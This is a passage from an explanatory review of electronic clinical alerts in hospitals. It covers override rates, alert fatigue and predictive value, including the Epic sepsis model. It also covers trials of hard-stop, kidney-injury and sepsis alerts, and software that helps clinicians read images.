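A doctor's promise to monitor a patient is also weak evidence that the monitoring happened. Slight and colleagues checked 121 overrides that they had judged appropriate at the first stage and for which the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended". Only 43 of the patients (35.5%) got the monitoring. Wright's team argues that alerts should let doctors order the test directly, because a separate step is easy to forget. That is sensible but may not be enough, since doctors using the Boston system could already order follow-up tests from the alert screen.

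Other reasons were more reliable than they looked. When doctors chose "patient has already tolerated combination", enough time had passed to support the claim in 81% of cases. In 80 cases they chose "other" without explanation, but the chart contained a possible justification in 70 of them, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. An unexplained "other" was thus a better sign of a defensible decision than a specific promise to monitor. Anyone using the log alone to identify careless doctors could easily pick the wrong ones.

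### Harm after overrides

Few researchers have followed patients after an override. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues found five studies that looked for injuries caused by the drugs, and reported that inappropriate overrides carried a higher risk of injury in all five.

One of these took place in the Boston intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, under the new record system. Pharmacists judged whether 2,448 overrides were appropriate. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of them. For these, other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, looked for the kind of injury the alert had warned about. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were still about six times as high when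 the override was inappropriate.

This is based on only 56 injuries, and reviewers were certain that the drug was to blame in only four. The most common injury, with 36 cases, was a change in the heart's electrical rhythm that shows up on a tracing. It can lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat, but many patients never notice it. In the one fatal case, the patient's tracing was already abnormal on admission, and a doctor overrode a warning about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to an HIV drug. The patient, who was also receiving a new antipsychotic, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers could say only that the override was possibly connected to the death.

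An American academic health centre that had also recently changed its record system found a similar but smaller difference. Its doctors overrode 95.7% of about 16,000 high-priority drug interaction alerts in a year, including 193 (87%) of those for combinations so dangerous that experts had previously designated them as hard stops. Reviewers considered only one of those 193 overrides appropriate. Among all the sampled high-priority alerts after which patients received the drug, reviewers found injuries following 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones.

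These results are good evidence that the reviewers' criteria identify riskier decisions, but weaker evidence of how many injuries doctors would have prevented by accepting the alerts. Reviewers judge an override partly by how vulnerable the patient was, such as whether the heart tracing was already abnormal, and vulnerable patients suffer more injuries whatever the doctor prescribes. Both hospitals also compared one group of overrides with another, without including similar patients whose doctors accepted the alerts. Some of those patients might have been harmed by the alternative drug or by going without treatment.

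Reviewers found no injury in most patients who received the drug after an inappropriate override (more than 80% in intensive care and more than 90% at the academic centre). A doctor who wrongly dismisses a warning will therefore usually see nothing bad happen, and has little chance to learn from experience which warnings mattered.

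## What causes alert fatigue, and what reduces it?

Hospitals can cut false alerts by writing better rules, but the rarity of a danger limits how far this can go.

### Rare dangers

An alert's positive predictive value depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it leaves alone. Prevalence is how common the danger is among the patients it checks. Together they give

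positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the system rightly flags, and the denominator adds those it wrongly flags.

One example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan later compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (6.6%) involved sepsis.

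The model flagged 6,971 stays, and only 843 of them involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%. It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, for a specificity of 83%. The formula gives

(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%

A patient's chance of sepsis was 6.6% before an alert and 12% after one. Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model correctly flagged. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

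A better model would help, but many of its alerts would still be false. If sensitivity and specificity both rose to 90%, the predictive value would be about 39%, so six in ten alerts would be false. For a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the same model would have a predictive value of about 0.9%, with 111 false alerts for each correct one. For half of those alerts to be correct, its specificity would have to reach 99.9%.

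### The second version of the sepsis model

In Epic's own tests, the first model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined, because Epic had identified it from billing codes. Later tests elsewhere mostly agreed with Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients, although the hospitals differed greatly.

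Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version did better at all four, with a predictive value of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version on the same patients.

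| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity of the four, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. A hospital therefore can't assume its alerts will have the predictive value another hospital reports.

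These figures count each visit once, as flagged or not flagged, but doctors get alerts hour by hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. By stay, the second version had a predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. They also took the model's recent scores at each hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Counted this way, the predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They used Epic's generic model, and tuning it to local patients would probably have improved both figures.

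According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### What one doctor can see

A doctor who sees one patient at a time has almost no way to measure an alert's accuracy. This helps explain how hundreds of hospitals could adopt a model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases without their doctors reporting the problem.

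If a harm affects 1 patient in 1,000, a doctor who treats 1,000 patients with a model that has 90% sensitivity and specificity will get about 101 alerts, of which on average 0.9 will be correct. There is a 41% chance that none will be correct. If the software is broken and flags one patient in ten at random, the doctor will get about 100 alerts, and probably none will be correct. So even after 1,000 patients, the doctor may well have had the same experience with an excellent model as with a useless one.

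Sepsis is common enough for a doctor to notice that most alerts are false, but the missed cases are harder to count. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis in a patient without an alert learns that the model missed one case, but can't infer from it that the model misses 67% of sepsis cases. Successes are also hard to recognise, because a patient who stays well after a doctor heeds a warning might have stayed well anyway.

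Measuring how well an alert works requires matching alerts with outcomes across thousands of patients. Hospitals have the records to do this, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without first testing them on their own patients.

### Overload or habit?

Researchers often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but they use the term for at least two processes. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time or attention to sort, and so miss what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond to an alert while it is new and gradually stop noticing it. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look might reduce desensitisation.

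Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for signs of both in three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

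The results for reminders partly fit the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. About a quarter of reminders, and almost a third of drug alerts, were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

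The drug alerts were much less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of new reminders from the month they first appeared. Only six had enough data. Acceptance of one peaked early and then fell, but it was a reminder about flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. This is only weak evidence against desensitisation, because six reminders are very few and clinicians who already received more than 4,000 reminders a year may have been tired of them before the new ones arrived.

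In an earlier randomised trial, which Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors did respond less over time to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may tire faster of requests that help a researcher than of advice about their own patients.

The evidence for overload is also limited because Ancker and colleagues measured how often clinicians accepted alerts without checking whether the alerts were appropriate. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding a repeat was 88%, and for drug alerts it was 99.9%. Fatigue could explain this, but the clinician could also have made a sound decision once and stuck to it. Clinicians who get more reminders per visit may also have sicker patients, for whom routine advice is more often unsuitable.

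In one small study, reviewers read the charts of patients whose doctors had overridden warfarin interaction alerts and judged which overrides were appropriate. The only factor they could link to inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is the best support for the fear that an overload of minor warnings leads doctors to disregard serious ones.

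People may also match how often they respond to an alarm to how often it is right. If a doctor learns from experience that about one alert in eight is correct, the doctor may come to act on about one in eight. This is a reasonable way to treat an unreliable source, and it can happen without exhaustion or boredom. But a doctor who can't tell which alerts are correct will then ignore about seven in eight of the correct ones too.

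### How would anyone know?

Few researchers who write about alert fatigue specify how to detect it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found an operational definition in only one. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which measures clinicians' exposure to alerts rather than the effect on them. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

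A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, since doctors are right to override most alerts if most are wrong. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert, because fatigued doctors should dismiss every type at a similar rate, whatever its merits. In the outpatient study where doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of alerts, override rates varied a lot by type. Drug interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. This suggests that doctors were paying attention but underestimating drug interactions in particular. If so, reducing the number of interaction alerts might do little good and could remove some that patients need. Showing more clearly how severe each interaction is might work better.

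Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. An appropriate response means accepting a good alert or overriding a bad one. The fall must be sustained because a busy winter or a staff shortage could cause a temporary dip. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

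The proposal improves on counting overrides, but it could fail where fatigue is most likely. Suppose 15% of alerts are correct, and a doctor at first follows 80% of the correct alerts and 30% of the wrong ones. The doctor's responses are then appropriate 71.5% of the time. If the doctor starts dismissing every alert without reading it, that figure rises to 85%, because 85% of the alerts are wrong. Researchers would avoid this problem by tracking the share of correct alerts that doctors follow (*g* in the earlier formula) separately from responses to wrong alerts.

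A baseline is also hard to find in a hospital that turned on its alerts years ago, and a doctor who ignored them from the first day would show no decline.

Asking clinicians doesn't settle the matter either. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, said that staff felt no fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of family doctors. The doctors valued reminders as a safety net but complained that there were too many and that some were inaccurate or did not reflect the patient's circumstances. Some also doubted themselves after ignoring a reminder, which suggests they were not indifferent to it.

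### Switching alerts off

The simplest remedy is to remove bad alerts. Clinicians at Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group, were seeing more than three million alerts a month before it set up a committee to review them, according to the clinic's *Fighting Alert Fatigue to Improve Patient Safety and Standardization of Care*. Anyone who wants a new alert must explain what problem it would solve and how they would measure success. The committee also switches off old alerts that are ineffective. When one department asked for an alert about overdue tests, the committee added the tests to an existing checklist instead, so the reminder didn't interrupt anyone.

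Removing irrelevant alerts is sensible, but its effect is easy to overstate. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after such a change. The rate could fall that much without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They now override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. This spares them 50 interruptions, which is worth something, but the lower rate doesn't show that they notice more of the important alerts.

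Hospitals also silence an alert for a while after it first appears. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each sepsis alert, the number of alerts fell substantially but the predictive value stayed low. In the Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing lowered the model's hour-by-hour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, which silences the alert they need later.

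Suppressing repeated drug alerts, as Ancker and colleagues recommend, should be safer than suppressing repeated sepsis alerts. A drug interaction that a doctor has already considered usually changes little between prescription renewals, but a patient's risk of sepsis can change within hours.

Removing an alert is harder than adding one. Hospitals worry about safety and face pressure from patient safety groups, and software vendors have legal reasons for leaving warnings on.

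### Changing who sees them and how

Hospitals can also redesign the alerts they keep. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts to see which designs doctors accepted most often. Only tailoring alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists instead of doctors, seemed to raise acceptance. Ranking alerts by severity, adding buttons for common corrections, and requiring a reason for each override did not appear to help.

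The finding about severity is surprising, since ranking alerts should direct attention to the worst dangers. The result may depend on how well a hospital ranks its alerts and how it handles the less severe ones. A red label adds little if the doctor has already seen ten that morning. Doctors may also override even a short list of the most serious alerts, as they did at the American academic health centre.

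Sending alerts to pharmacists probably works because they read the chart, discard the irrelevant warnings and contact the doctor about the rest. The doctor then hears from a colleague who has a specific reason to call. Hussain and colleagues mention the etiquette of giving advice as another possible reason. But the pharmacists still have to read the false alerts, as they did in Leuven.

The evidence for role tailoring is also limited. The comparison used the 22 studies that had checked patients' charts for changes to prescriptions, and pharmacists received the alerts in only four of them. The studies came from different hospitals, which may have differed in many ways besides who received the alerts.

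Hussain and colleagues excluded studies that measured acceptance only by counting clicks in the alert window, a method that misses doctors who dismiss a warning and then act on it. Three studies measured acceptance from both clicks and patients' charts, and the rates from the charts were about twice as high. A hospital that switched from clicks to charts while redesigning its alerts could therefore report a large rise in acceptance even if the redesign had no effect.

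### Filtering by machine learning

Machine learning software finds patterns in past records instead of following rules experts wrote. Hospitals can use it to suppress irrelevant alerts or look for prescriptions that are unusual for a particular kind of patient.

Early results are good by the usual measures. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports on MedGuard, a system that checks whether a prescription fits the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of them. A similar system, MedAware, raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions in a hospital ward, with 43% accepted. These rates are far better than those for ordinary interaction alerts. However, some accepted MedGuard alerts only led a doctor to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to agree to than changing a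 drug.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that when Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared MedAware with its older rules, the new system produced almost 100 times fewer alerts, and these were five times more clinically relevant. That would be a relief for doctors. But if "five times more relevant" refers to each alert, the new system raised only about a twentieth as many relevant alerts (five divided by 100). Whether patients were worse off depends on what the missing alerts were about and whether doctors had been reading them.

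The two kinds of system also detect different mistakes. At two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. A hospital that ran MedAware alongside all of its old rules would therefore get more alerts.

*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and van de Garde, 2024) reviewed research on using AI to reduce alert fatigue. The included studies reported fewer inappropriate alerts, but none reported testing the software on data from elsewhere. The first Epic sepsis model shows why such testing matters.

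*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out another risk of training a filter on doctors' past responses. If the software learns to hide whatever doctors usually dismiss, it will also learn their mistakes. Where many overrides are inappropriate, such a filter could hide the warnings that doctors most need to reconsider. Once an alert is hidden, doctors can no longer respond to it differently, so the software gets no evidence that hiding it was wrong.

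The same paper describes a filter that avoids this problem by using facts about the patient. If the records show that someone with a listed drug allergy has since taken the drug safely, the software marks the patient as tolerating it, and the hospital can suppress the allergy alert. The filter works for only one kind of false alert, but a pharmacist can check the reasoning.

### The hard-stop trial

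A hospital can also make an alert almost impossible to ignore. Brian Strom, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, tried this with an alert about prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes him calling the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The warning was therefore relevant, but Strom thought doctors were seeing so many warnings that they had stopped taking in even the important ones.

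His team ran a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia, starting in August 2006. One group got the "nearly hard-stop" alert, which doctors could get past only with a telephone call or a specific reason. The other group got the usual practice, a warning from a pharmacist. The hospitals' ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the new alert so obviously better that leaving half of the clinicians without it would be unethical.

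A response counted as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group, an effect on prescribing that few changes to an alert have matched. The comparison group's low rate is also a reason not to expect too much from handing alerts to pharmacists.

But in February 2007, after six months, the same ethics board stopped the trial. Four patients in the hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed immediately, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

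If doctors in the hard-stop group had responded like those in the comparison group, they would have held back about 26 orders instead of 111, so the alert changed about 85 decisions. Four of those changes, or about one in 21, came with a delay serious enough to worry the board. The hospitals would have to weigh these delays against the bleeding that the alert prevented, which can't be measured by counting orders. Some of the doctors who got past the alert may also have been right to do so, since some patients need both drugs.

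A doctor who has information the computer lacks can override an ordinary alert at once. A hard stop makes both good and bad advice harder to dismiss, so it raises both *g* and *b*. Blocking an order also leaves the patient without treatment until somebody enters another one. The computer had no way of checking whether anybody had entered one.

By the time the results appeared in 2010, the hospitals relied on a phone call from a pharmacist whenever a doctor ordered both drugs. About 300 of their patients a year still received the combination.

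## Do alerts improve care when most are overridden?

The Philadelphia trial measured whether doctors cancelled the order, but not whether fewer patients bled. Most research on alerts has the same gap. It shows that alerts change what clinicians do, usually only slightly. The evidence that alerts make patients healthier is much weaker. In one large trial, an alert may have caused deaths at two of the six hospitals.

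### Three outcomes

An alert can succeed or fail at three stages. Clinicians may or may not do what it recommends. If they do, they may make fewer errors, such as prescribing the wrong dose. Fewer errors may then mean fewer patient injuries and deaths.

Researchers often measure only how alerts affect what clinicians order, because the record system already logs those orders. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)*, reviewed 106 randomised trials. In 60 of them, the main outcome measured only the process of care, not patients' health.

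Any effect an alert has on patients' health will be smaller than its effect on their treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert raises the share of patients who get a treatment by six percentage points, and that the treatment prevents a heart attack in one of every 20 patients who get it. The alert then prevents heart attacks in 0.3% of patients. That may well be worthwhile, but if 10% of patients would otherwise have had a heart attack, a trial would need more than 150,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial that finds no benefit therefore doesn't prove that an alert is useless.

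An alert can also have no overall benefit. It may lead doctors to record a diagnosis without changing the treatment, or to give a treatment that helps some patients but harms others.

An alert that doctors override nine times in ten can still improve care if they follow it for the patients who need the change.

### The effect on clinicians

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, combined 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (margin of error 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so decision support would raise the share to about 45% and leave more than half without it. McDonald's printed reminders produced a gain of 29 points in 1976.

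Results varied widely around the average, with gains of 10 to 62 points in a quarter of the trials. Gains were larger in children's medicine and where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation.

Systems that made clinicians give a reason for declining a recommendation did 4.8 points better than others, and systems that let them carry it out directly did 4.4 points better. Both figures come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the hospitals could explain them. The first figure also conflicts with Hussain's review of alert designs, in which requiring a reason did not seem to help. Kwan and colleagues concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement still depends largely on trial and error.

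They suspect that hospitals often choose an alert because it is easy to install. Their example is a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. A doctor with a very sick patient mainly worries that the patient will get worse, and a reminder about antibiotic overuse doesn't address that worry.

Only 30 of the trials reported patient outcomes as simple percentages. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. The outcomes included deaths and bleeding as well as blood pressure and cholesterol targets, so the median is not an estimate of lives saved. It is consistent with a small benefit or none.

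### Medication errors and injuries

The best summary of the evidence on medication alerts is *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by AHRQ, the US government's patient safety agency, that draws mainly on 27 earlier reviews. It found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with decision support reduces medication errors, but only weak evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. Studies generally measured benefits and unintended harms in different places, so the net benefit is hard to estimate.

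Errors can fall a lot without much change in injuries. AHRQ cites an estimate that only 27% of drug injuries in hospital are preventable, since patients can react badly to a correct prescription. If alerts halved the preventable injuries, the total would fall by about 14%. Many errors also injure nobody, as the studies of overridden alerts found.

Some of the most impressive results are old, including a 55% reduction in errors that nobody had intercepted, found in one early randomised trial. In that period, leaders in the field built systems for their own hospitals and kept refining them. Most American hospitals now use vendor software that is less tailored to local needs. When the Boston intensive care units switched to vendor software, their kidney alerts got worse.

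Study design also affects how effective alerts appear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that prescribing improved in 50 of 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of 13 randomised trials. The non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital switched on an alert, so other changes at the time could account for some of the improvement. Only 12 of the 56 allowed for seasonal changes. Eleven studies in the review reported patient outcomes, and seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care.

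### The kidney injury trial

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter the blood. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and they are far more likely to die than other patients. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record fewer than half of the cases. A computer can detect it from a routine blood test, so it seems ideal for an alert. Many hospitals had already installed one before Wilson, Martin and colleagues reported a large randomised trial in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021).

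The trial included 6,030 adults at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The record system checked for a sharp rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The threshold was either a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or a rise to 1.5 times the patient's lowest level in the past week. When someone opened the chart of a patient who met the threshold, the system randomly assigned the patient to the alert or to usual care.

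In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could place orders opened the patient's chart. It let the clinician add the diagnosis to the record and linked to a menu of tests, but it didn't recommend treatment for the particular patient. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis silenced the pop-up for that clinician for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the system logged alerts without displaying them. The ethics boards did not require consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect patients' welfare.

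Clinicians did notice the alert. Within a day, they had ordered an intravenous drip for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group. They also ordered slightly more urine and blood tests for the alert group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% of those patients, compared with 63% under usual care. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had progressed to a more severe stage, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group. In both groups, 8.9% died.

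Results differed between the teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, a difference that chance could easily explain. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 people (15.6%) died in the alert group and 33 (8.6%) in the usual-care group. An outside safety board examined the data four times during the trial but did not analyze the hospitals separately.

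Wilson and colleagues looked for an explanation and did not find one.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The alert group was sicker to begin with | Age, severity of illness and other differences | Relative risk of death fell from 1.82 to 1.58 |
| The usual-care group was unusually lucky | Death rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial | Also 8.6% |
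| Doctors gave too much fluid | Fluid orders, breathing rate, oxygen levels | No sign of it |
| Doctors changed drugs or called in kidney specialists | Drug exposure and consultations | No sign of it |
| The alerts went to the wrong staff | Share that went to senior doctors | No sign of it |
| Clinicians had alert fatigue | Number of other alerts | No sign of it |
| The alert distracted clinicians from more important care | Not tested | Unknown |
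| Smaller hospitals had fewer safeguards against mistakes | Not tested | Unknown |
| Clinicians felt pressure to act, perhaps for legal reasons | Not tested | Unknown |

For the four explanations with "no sign of it", the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference was caused by something that happened after the alert. With only 92 deaths, this method could easily miss a real cause. It also can't detect a combination of small causes that differ from patient to patient.

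Chance is still a serious possibility, even though a difference this large would arise only about three times in 1,000 if the alert had no effect. The researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results, and anyone who divides up a trial in enough ways will find something striking. Their planned comparison of the six individual hospitals gave only borderline evidence that the alert's effect differed between them. They describe the finding as a hypothesis for others to test. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, noted that the team's earlier trial at another hospital had, if anything, hinted at harm. In that trial, 7.7% of patients with alerts died, compared with 7.1% of those without, a difference well within chance.

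The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The alert group at the non-teaching hospitals had seven extra deaths per 100 patients, yet across the whole trial the alert led to extra drips for fewer than four patients in 100. Unless clinicians at those two hospitals reacted much more strongly, the alert would have had to cause more deaths than visible changes in treatment. It is more plausible that the alert did less harm and chance exaggerated it.

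The overall result is more reliable, because the trial was large enough to detect a 20% reduction in bad outcomes and found no reduction. The most likely reason is that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it sooner may not be able to treat it much better.

Other research on kidney alerts is a little more encouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients. Clinicians also gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, and used dialysis more. The favourable results again come mostly from weaker study designs. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies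 found that patients did better, while the three randomised trials were less favourable.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts have a better chance of helping, because doctors can respond with antibiotics and the timing matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials in which alerts sped up treatment. In one, an early warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in that group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%.

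Both trials were small, with about 600 patients each. Larger studies report fewer deaths, but most of them can't show that the alerts were the cause. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed the records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service and found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after groups of hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools. Once the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the fall was significant in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

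The 2026 review also covers a study of a machine learning alert that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Its analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis linked lower mortality to clinicians' confirming the alert. The study was prospective, with data collected as events happened, but it did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and those patients might do better anyway. The study can therefore show that prompt responses are associated with survival, but not how many patients would have died without the alert.

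The strongest evidence comes from a stepped-wedge trial in Saudi Arabia, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024). In this design, every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. The alert first ran silently on all 45 wards, and about every two months the researchers made it visible on five more. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

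After a visible alert, clinicians were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours as after a silent one. In the main analysis, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days.

However, the raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. The 15% reduction appears only after a statistical adjustment, which is necessary because patients with visible alerts mostly came later in the trial, which ran from 2019 to 2021. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, reports that 11.8% of these patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If the adjustment is right, the alert saved lives, but the raw rates don't show it because the patients with visible alerts were sicker. Some or all of the benefit is an artefact if the adjustment overcorrects for the pandemic.

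Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* adds that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. Even after adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to start dialysis, to need an emergency resuscitation team and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. Some of these differences may be side effects of treating more people for suspected sepsis.

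The Saudi trial is better evidence of benefit than a simple before-and-after comparison, because wards got the alerts in random order. It is weaker evidence than the kidney trial, which compared patients at the same hospitals at the same time.

### Software that reads images

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas in an image or video for a clinician to inspect, and it has produced larger gains than most alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main trials. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Repici and colleagues randomised 685 patients and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

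These are gains of 14 and 9 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the average trial of decision support. One reason may be that the software helps doctors with something they are already doing, looking for adenomas. They can inspect the marked spot at once and don't have to reconsider a decision already made.

But detecting an adenoma is only a step towards preventing cancer. In Repici's trial, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer or died of it. Some later trials found no improvement in detection.

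Breast screening provides evidence closer to what matters for patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

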